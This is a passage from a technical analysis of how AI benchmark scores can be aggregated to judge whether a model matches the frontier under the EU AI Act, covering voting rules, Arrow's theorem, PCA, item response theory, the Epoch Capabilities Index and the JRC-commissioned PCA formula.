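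Rank-based rules can be harder to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard, assuming that training on a task puts the model first on it. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under pairwise majority (which ranks one model above another if it wins on more tasks). The study concerns developers that want to come first, whereas a provider contesting its classification would rather come lower, and adding rival models to the pool requires no training on its part.

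### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining rankings has all of five modest-looking properties. Arrow had voters and social decisions in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) notes that others have since put criteria in the place of voters. With benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates, the conditions are:

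- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result for any combination of rankings that the benchmarks might produce.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking of all the models, possibly with ties but without cycles or gaps.
- Weak Pareto: if one model scores higher than another on every benchmark, it ranks higher overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single benchmark always settles the order of every pair of models that it separates.
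- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models depends only on how each benchmark ranks those two.

With three or more models, no method that starts from rankings meets all five conditions, so each rule in this section fails at least one. The Borda count fails independence, as the example with Model B shows.

Pairwise majority satisfies independence but can produce a cycle. Suppose three benchmarks rank the models X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. X beats Y on two benchmarks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. *Beyond Arrow* reports a real cycle from a test of formal logic. On accuracy, speed and output length taken together, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

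Dominance can leave pairs of models unranked. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, allowed unranked pairs and kept Arrow's other requirements except non-dictatorship. Under these conditions, there is always a group of voters that decides the ranking when it is unanimous, and a pair stays unranked whenever two members of the group have opposite preferences over it. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, explain that only the strong Pareto rule remains if the rule must also treat all voters alike and meet a slightly stronger Pareto condition. For benchmarks, the strong Pareto rule is weak dominance, so that is the only rule available to a regulator that accepts all these conditions.

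The drawback is that every benchmark has a veto. Duddy and Piggins quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who said that decisions in such systems are "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". They also discuss a softer alternative that reports the share of voters on each side. With benchmarks as the voters, it might report that A leads R on half of them. This is useful, but a legal finding would still need a cut-off, which would turn the method into a counting rule. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, publish incomplete rankings of optimisation algorithms, leaving some pairs unranked.

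Arrow's theorem assumes that a method must work for every possible combination of rankings. Arrow's reason was that people choose a method before they know the rankings. This reason also applies to benchmarks, because a regulator has to write its rule before the next models come out. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued, about moral values, that the demand makes no sense because a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. Her objection is fair for a leaderboard that already exists.

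### What this means for a yes-or-no verdict

The theorem allows a consistent yes-or-no verdict against a fixed reference model, R. One rule that gives such a verdict requires a candidate to match R on a majority of benchmarks, where the number of benchmarks is odd and at least three. The rule gives an answer for any set of scores, and it sorts models into only two groups, so no cycle can arise. A candidate that leads on every benchmark passes, no single benchmark decides every case, and the verdict on a candidate depends only on its scores and R's.

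This works because R's scores supply more information than a ranking. They turn every benchmark into a scale with two grades, "reaches R's level" and "does not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that methods based on grades can satisfy suitably reworded versions of all Arrow's conditions, and gives the median grade as an example. With two grades and an odd number of benchmarks, the median grade is the majority verdict. But the grades must mean the same thing to everyone who gives them, or a similar impossibility result applies. A regulator that uses a counting rule in effect declares that reaching R's level counts the same on every benchmark.

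Averages avoid the theorem in a similar way, but they need stronger assumptions. The economist Amartya Sen showed that differences must be comparable between voters, as well as measurable on each voter's own scale. For benchmarks, making differences comparable is the normalisation problem again.

Arrow's theorem does become relevant when the regulator has to choose R. To find the most advanced of three or more models, the regulator would have to rank them, and all the ranking methods above have defects. The choice of R can also change later verdicts. In the cycle above, let X be the reference model and let a candidate pass if it beats the reference on at least two of the three benchmarks. Z passes and Y fails. If the regulator then makes Z the reference, Y passes, although no scores have changed.

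### When the scores have enough structure

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues drop the requirement that a method work for every possible combination of rankings, and look for patterns in real scores under which pairwise majority satisfies the remaining conditions. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. It holds if one can place the models on a line so that, for every criterion, models rank lower as one moves away from the top-ranked model in either direction. When it holds for an odd number of criteria, majority comparisons can't form a cycle.

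On questions about human ageing, for example, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. All three rankings are single-peaked when the models are lined up with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle, and it beats each of the others on two of the three criteria.

The researchers also tested two other patterns. In the first, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one group entirely above the other, though criteria may disagree about which group is on top. In the second, no two criteria disagree about more than one pair of models.

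The data were HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Gordienko and colleagues formed 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 combinations. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject.

This figure is weak evidence about combining different benchmarks, because the voters in the study were six metrics rather than benchmarks. Four were slightly different ways of marking an answer correct, and the other two were running time and output length. Of the 415 combinations that used only the accuracy metrics, 411 passed, as expected for four versions of the same measurement. Of the 3,071 that included time or length, 1,015 (33%) passed. Most of the model sets were also small (50 of the 83 were random groups of three or four), and larger sets passed less often. A frontier finding would combine tests of science, mathematics and programming.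 These resemble each other less than four ways of marking the same answers do, but probably more than accuracy resembles speed.

Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for a coherent ranking. Across all combinations and subjects, majority comparisons gave a ranking without cycles 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, the figure was 81%. Cycles are therefore possible but not typical. The section on re-scoring experiments covers the results of applying voting rules to whole leaderboards.

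When there is a cycle, the researchers advise checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository for machine-learning experiments. Majority comparisons gave a full ranking on 40 of the datasets and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the procedure produced a shortlist that left out at least one model. A regulator could use such a shortlist as its group of "most advanced" models, but would then have to decide whether a candidate must match all of them or only one.

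## Latent-ability models, and the evidence that one ability underlies the scores

A latent-ability model uses benchmark scores to estimate an ability that nobody can observe directly, much as a school infers a pupil's mathematical ability from several exams. The regulator then compares these estimates, whereas averages, counts and rankings use the scores themselves. The weights come from the pattern of scores across many AI models, so no committee has to choose them. Some of these methods can also compare AI models that took different tests. Whether the result is a fair measure of frontier parity depends on how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single ability explains.

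### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of scores along which models differ most. It has three steps:

1. Standardise the scores, as in the section on averages, so that every benchmark has a variance of 1.
2. Find the weights that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win. The result is the first principal component, PC1. The second, PC2, is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with PC1, and so on.
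3. Project each model onto PC1 by multiplying its standardised scores by the weights and adding them up.

The table applies this to the invented profiles of R, A, B and the much weaker old model C. All four weights are about 0.50.

| Standardised scores (invented) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.29 |
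| B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| C | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.68 | −1.72 | −3.43 |

PC1 explains 98% of the variance, so reconstructing all 16 standardised scores from the last column alone would leave squared errors totalling only 2% of the original variation. But almost all of that 98% comes from the distance between C and the other three. A regulator would care about A's lead over R, which is less than 0.2, compared with a gap of about 4.5 between R and C.

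Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculates PC1's share by dividing its variance by the total variance of all components, which is n for n standardised benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. For twelve benchmarks, that is 8% when r is 0, 54% when r is 0.5 and 77% when r is 0.75. A large share is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation.

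Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components reflect real patterns. It compares each component's variance with what random data of the same size would produce. Instead of PCA, many studies use factor analysis, which separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. Its percentages of explained variance sometimes refer only to the shared part, so they can't always be compared with PCA's.

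PCA also needs a complete table of scores. If a model has no score on one of the benchmarks, someone has to drop the model, drop the benchmark or guess the missing score. The next section covers the PCA formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the AI Act.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where pupils often sit different exams. It starts from single questions rather than total scores. The simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ:

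probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − δ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by 1, and to 88% when the gap is 2.

The one-parameter model assumes that all questions separate strong and weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model adds a slope α for each question, so the probability of a correct answer becomes σ(α(θ − δ)). With a slope of 2, a test-taker whose θ exceeds δ by 1 has an 88% chance of answering correctly. A question that depends heavily on luck, or has a wrong answer key, gets a slope near zero and hardly affects ability estimates. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-parameter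 model as a starting point.

These parameters work as weights. A question's information about a model's ability is α²p(1 − p), where α is the slope and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. When that chance is 50%, doubling the slope quadruples the information. For a given slope, a question the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly provides about a fifth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. So easy questions do little to separate the leading models, even if they make up most of a test.

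AI data fit the traditional theory poorly. Human exams have many test-takers and few questions, and the standard methods often assume that abilities follow a bell curve. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks have far more questions, and that AI models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. It therefore estimates each model's ability directly, without assuming any distribution.

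### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, which is the number that Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model should score 50%.
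- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Its expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI.

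The equation can also be used to calculate a model's capability from its score. A score of 70% corresponds to a capability of 145.4 + ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ α, which is 156.0 on WeirdML and 149.4 on ARC-AGI. Real models' scores rarely fit one curve exactly, so Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by minimising the squared errors. Epoch's current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity it estimates. Epoch publishes the average for each model, with a 90% interval. The method could also give the probability that a candidate's capability is at least as high as the reference model's, which is closer to the AI Act's test than a ranking is.

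### How Epoch pins the scale

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties and halving all slopes also leaves the predicted scores the same. Researchers therefore have to set two values themselves. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now stretches and shifts the fitted scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

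The Rosetta Stone paper puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 on its capability scale, OpenAI's o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. o3 is therefore five sixths of the way from Claude to GPT-5, and would score 146.7 with those two models as fixed points. The two fixed scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

A pass mark set as a percentage of the leader's ECI would have the same weakness as distance to a reference, because the zero point is arbitrary. With the leader at 160, a 95% pass mark would be 152. If Epoch had set the two models that fix its scale at 30 and 50, every score would be 100 points lower. The leader would score 60 and the pass mark would be 57, which is 157 on the present scale. A fixed gap in points would avoid this problem, as long as the regulator converted it whenever the scale changed.

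Even the size of a gap depends on the chosen curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI points to IQ points, whose spacing also comes from modelling assumptions. Ho and colleagues' own tests support this view. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores equally well, explaining 87% of the variation compared with 86% for the S-curve. Two curves that fit the data equally well could therefore give different gaps between the same two models.

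### Models that took different tests

In the example above, a model that scored 59% on WeirdML and another that scored 72% on ARC-AGI would both get about 150, although they have no test in common. They can be compared only because other models took both tests, and those models' scores show how difficult each test is. The Rosetta Stone paper has scores for about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so it relies on many such links.

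The method can work without filling in missing scores. It assumes that a model's results on the tests it didn't take would have fallen around the same curve, and that the reason a score is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. The first assumption can fail if a model is much better at programming than at anything else. If it has taken only programming tests, its ECI will be too high. The second can fail because developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that they may pick flattering ones, and it tries to limit the problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. A provider that wanted to avoid classification could instead leave out its best results.

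Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common 0-to-1 scale. Scores outside that range help little in estimating capability, because the curve is nearly flat there, so very different capabilities produce almost the same score. This matters most for leading models, which score above 90% on many older benchmarks.

A model's ECI can change even if its scores stay the same, because Epoch estimates the capabilities of all models and the difficulties and slopes of all benchmarks together. Suppose a model scores 40% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and an estimated difficulty of 160 (invented figures). Taken alone, that result implies a capability of about 156. If stronger models then take the test and the estimated difficulty falls to 157, the same 40% implies a capability of about 153. Ho and colleagues expect such corrections,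 since they think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models have done well. New scores for either of the two fixed models would also shift every other model's ECI. A regulator that used the index would need to freeze a version of it, so that both sides knew which estimate applied on the date of notification.

The choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new answers from models. Ordinary IRT avoids this by working with individual questions, but models' answers to individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks.

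### How many abilities researchers have found

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) explains that an IRT model with one ability per AI model cannot show whether that ability is a mix of several distinct ones. To find out, researchers have to examine the correlations or compare IRT models with different numbers of abilities.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies to examine whether a single ability underlies benchmark scores. It analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), and concluded that capabilities were "not monolithic". Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning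 and worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. But there were almost as many tasks as models, and the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual statistical measures.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. One factor alone did not fit the data well, so they added a narrower one for knowledge and reading. They also warned that their tests, nine of which came from MMLU, covered a narrow range, which may have inflated the general factor.

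Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied PCA to 77 models on eight benchmarks. PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together explained about 97%. PC1 was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, PC2 emphasised mathematics and programming, and PC3 mainly programming. Within each family of models, PC1 rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The researchers also used the components to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps), with a formula fitted only to weaker models. The components can therefore help predict performance beyond the scores they summarise, but the study used several of them, not just PC1.

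More recent models show a similar pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The snapshot had complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. PC1 explained 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Its data came from the same firm, so the two results are not fully independent.

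The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites another 2026 study that used more permissive rules and found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. General factors can also appear within a single field. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creative work and found that one factor explained 82% of the variance. That factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A creativity index and a reasoning index could therefore each look like a measure of general ability and still rank some models differently.

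### The "Claudiness" dimension

Epoch's data may contain a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a PCA of the scores behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Epoch filled in each missing score using the five most similar cases. The first component (PC1) had only positive weights and explained about half the variance, well below the 80% in other studies. By the formula above, half the variance corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5.

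PC2 gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The top five models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. PC2 was only borderline significant in parallel analysis, but the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agents that write code. Ho and colleagues found something similar when they compared actual scores with their equation's predictions. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

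Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce a large PC1. In the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves performance on all tasks. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. The distinction matters for regulation because, in the contingent world, a developer could build a model that led in one dangerous field but was mediocre elsewhere, and its PC1 score would be unremarkable.

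### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities (θ) and gives each question a loading (k), or weight, for each ability. In Krumdick and colleagues' notation, the formula becomes σ(α(θ₁k₁ + θ₂k₂ + … − δ)). If a question has loadings of 0.8 on mathematics and 0.2 on knowledge, a model with a mathematics ability of 2 and a knowledge ability of 0 has a combined ability of 1.6 for that question, while a model with those abilities reversed has 0.4. Strength in one ability can still make up for weakness in another, but how much depends on the question's loadings.

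Krumdick and colleagues tested whether the extra abilities help predict new results. They ran 65 models on about 110,000 questions from 163 tasks, and held out 112 of the tasks. Their method, which keeps one general ability and adds several narrower ones, used a model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its scores on the held-out tasks, with an average error below 7 percentage points. It did better than IRT with a single ability. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now make up most of the frontier, but a preliminary check suggested that the results also apply to them.

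In August 2026 another group of researchers extended Epoch's index to four abilities: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. The extended index predicted held-out scores much better than an index with one ability. But only 6% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added further assumptions. One was that each new release in a family, such as OpenAI's GPT models, is probably better than the last. That is sensible in research, but in a legal procedure a provider could object that its model's estimate partly reflected the success of earlier models.

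Estimating several abilities instead of one also brings back the original problem of how to combine results. An AI model might match the frontier on agentic tasks but fall short in science, and the regulator would again have to decide whether to average the abilities, require parity on all of them, or count how many reach parity.

### Why correlated scores may not settle a close case

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch cites this agreement as the motivation for its single index. But if scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 still put about a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

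The disagreement is probably greater among the leading models. In the invented profiles, for example, MMLU-Pro and MATH-level-5 correlate at 0.95 across all four models. Without C, the correlation is −0.96, because A is the best of the remaining three at mathematics and the worst at general knowledge. PC1 still explains 97% of the variance, but it now has positive weights for mathematics and programming and negative weights for the other two benchmarks, so it measures specialisation rather than general ability.

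The same thing happens in larger samples. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability, with a standard deviation of 2, and a benchmark-specific strength, with a standard deviation of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.5 among the leaders, while their benchmark-specific strengths vary as much as before, the correlation among them falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. With normally distributed scores, two benchmarks would rank a pair of models in the same order 80% of the time in the whole field but only 56% of the time among the leaders, compared with 50% by chance.

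Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations even between benchmarks that rank current models differently. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, has results for models from 2019 to 2025, while Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024.

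Two studies tried to remove the effects of release date and model size statistically. Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date and repeated the factor analysis, extracting three factors each time. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 75% to 60%. The drop is very uncertain because the data covered only 96 configurations, and its 95% interval runs from −5 to 33 percentage points. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu's summary of that work, removing the estimated effect of size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Both adjustments suggest that benchmark scores are less correlated among models of similar age and size than the headline correlations imply. They don't show that the general factor is an illusion,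 because newer and larger models are in fact more capable.

Krakauer compared models from the same period directly, using four benchmarks. The first principal component (PC1) explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. The drop fits the argument, but the last group had only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, PC1 would explain more than half the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated, so the 64% figure is almost no evidence about the true structure.

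The leaders are also very close together. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's rate of about 0.55 units a year. Small changes in the selection of tests could reorder models that close, and ranking them leaves much less room for error than ranking 179 models.

The published intervals may also be too narrow for specialised models. The ECI equation treats each deviation from the curve as independent noise, but a single strength may explain why a model does better than expected on four programming tests. If the deviations are independent, averaging four equally informative results halves the typical error. If they correlate at 0.5, the error shrinks by only about a fifth, and the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide as it would be under independence.

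### The case for a single index

Ho and colleagues, who developed the index, say that capability is not really one number and that they chose the simplest model to see whether it would be useful. They then compared their estimates with time horizons, which they had not used to fit the equation. A model's estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. A regulator that could look at only one number would usually do better with this index than with any one test.

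The way language models are trained also gives a theoretical reason to expect a strong general factor. They all learn first by predicting internet text, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this shared objective dominates their performance on very different tests. This argument was more convincing when later training was a small addition. Developers now invest heavily in specialised training for particular kinds of work, which Epoch considers stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is.

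The best recent evidence for a single index comes from Zhu, who predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in held-out scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The three factors had no advantage under a different family of prediction methods, though those methods fitted less well overall. So separate abilities exist, but including them in the model improves predictions only slightly across the whole field.

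Defenders could also say that weak correlations among the leaders do not prove that the leaders have different abilities. When models are nearly equal, sampling error makes up a larger part of the differences between their scores, and that alone reduces the correlations. More questions and repeated runs would help separate the two explanations, because they reduce sampling error but not real specialisation.

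This uncertainty is unlikely to change the verdict for a model far behind the leaders on a broad set of tests. In a close case, the typical prediction error matters more than the share of variance explained. In Zhu's study, predictions of a model's score on a held-out benchmark from the simple average were typically off by about 0.47 standard deviations. That error is small compared with the gap between an old model and a new one, but it could easily exceed the gap between two models released in the same month.

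## The method proposed to the Commission's research centre

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) published the most detailed proposal so far for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities, written for it by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Their method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to combine a model's scores on a set of benchmarks into one number. The model counts as having high-impact capabilities if that number is at least as high as a reference model's. They think this may be more robust than counting training computation, which doesn't reflect the quality of the training data.

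The study is one of six by outside experts and does not state the Commission's position. The editors' note describes its contents as its authors' opinion. According to the Joint Research Centre, the experts worked closely with the AI Office, and their work informed the guidelines of July 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues address only the definition in Article 3(64) and leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

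### Choosing the benchmarks

The study suggests five criteria for a benchmark:

- General acceptance: researchers have cited it more than 100 times, for example, or developers use it to compare frontier models.
- Generality: it measures general capabilities, or adds a skill that the other benchmarks don't test.
- Room for improvement: a benchmark is "saturated", and no longer usable, once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling.
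- Public availability: providers can get all the questions and run the test themselves.
- Moderate cost: a run costs no more than about $1,000 and takes one skilled person no more than three days.

These are rules of thumb, and the body that selects the benchmarks would make the final decision. The saturation rule is lenient. If the three best models all scored 97%, the benchmark would still qualify, although it would be of little use for ranking them. To apply the rule, the regulator must also know which three models are the most capable, and the benchmarks are partly meant to establish that.

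Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks. Four are the tests in the invented profiles: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. The other two test models as agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems for a coding agent to fix, and MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering. Both are expensive to run, so they recommend a smaller version of each. The smaller SWE-bench Verified would have 50 tasks, giving a sampling error of about seven percentage points for a model that solves half of them. Three of the six benchmarks involve writing software, so if the weights were roughly equal, software would account for about half the total weight.

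### The trial and its formula

The researchers ran only the first four benchmarks, on 33 models, so their formula includes no test of agents. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

where M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

A model passes if it scores at least 0.99, which is what OpenAI's GPT-4o scored. The researchers call this choice of reference model arbitrary and say OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

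Each coefficient shows how much the total rises when its benchmark's score rises by 1, from 0% to 100%. One percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds 0.0327 to the total, about as much as 1.65 points on HumanEval. The constant, −5.25, makes the 33 models' average total 0. It doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-4o because it is part of both models' totals.

The next table works the formula for GPT-4o and for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

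| | Coefficient | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: contribution | Qwen2.5-72B: score | Qwen2.5-72B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.714 | 1.856 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.449 | 1.468 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.603 | 1.387 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.823 | 1.630 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.98 | | 1.09 |

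Qwen2.5-72B scores lower than GPT-4o in general knowledge and programming, but its lead of almost 13 points in mathematics more than offsets this, so it passes. Nine of the 33 models pass, including GPT-4o. If the threshold were set at o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two would pass.

GPT-4o's total in the table is slightly below its official 0.993 because the published coefficients are rounded. A provider that used the rounded formula with the published line of 0.99 would find that GPT-4o fails its own test. To avoid this, a regulator would have to publish more decimal places.

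### Why the weights are nearly equal and the coefficients are not

The study also reports each benchmark's share of the PC1 weights, and the shares are nearly equal. They apply to standardised scores, whereas the coefficients apply to raw scores. The researchers convert the PC1 weights to coefficients by dividing each one by the standard deviation of that benchmark's scores across the 33 models.

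| | Share of PC1 weights | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Coefficient on raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 26.4% | 20 | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 25.1% | 15 | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | 25.1% | 22 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 23.3% | 23 | 1.98 |

GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 both have a PC1 weight of about 0.50 (the squares of the four weights add up to 1). Dividing each weight by the spread of the models' scores on that test gives 3.27 for GPQA-diamond (spread 0.153) and 2.30 for MATH-level-5 (spread 0.218). A point on GPQA-diamond counts for more only because the 33 models' scores are closer together on that test. The researchers did not judge science to be more important than mathematics.

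### Faulty data in the trial

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept with "many known failures". They filled in a few missing scores using a statistical method based on PCA, and the table doesn't show which ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 as a rival to o1, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. It scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would score 25%.

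The researchers warn that there may be more such cases, and the table appears to contain some. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but only 1.5% on GPQA-diamond. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, just above o1-preview. That figure is almost certainly a filled-in value or an error.

Four models scored below 23% on HumanEval: DeepSeek-R1, two Llama 2 models and Gemma 2 9B. Their scores affect the formula even though the models are far from the threshold. Without them, the standard deviation on HumanEval falls from 23 points to about 10. Repeating the PCA on the other 29 models raises HumanEval's coefficient from 1.98 to about 4.7, which puts Qwen2.5-72B just below GPT-4o. The other eight models that passed still pass. So whether Qwen2.5-72B counts as frontier depends on how low those four scores are, and at least one of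 them came from a failed run.

The same rows help explain another of the study's caveats, the low share of variance explained by PC1. In the trial, PC1 explains 69% of the variance, PC2 18% and PC3 6%, whereas Ruan and colleagues, whose work inspired the method, found nearly 80% for PC1. Without the four models, PC1's share rises to about 79%, so the low figure probably reflects the quality of the data more than the structure of the models' abilities.

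### The simplified version

If simplicity is the regulator's priority, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a version that is easier to explain and that they think loses very little accuracy. It puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, so the result is also between 0 and 1. The weights can come from a PCA, which in the trial gave almost exactly 0.25 to each benchmark. The regulator can also set them according to how important it thinks each benchmark is, perhaps with expert advice.

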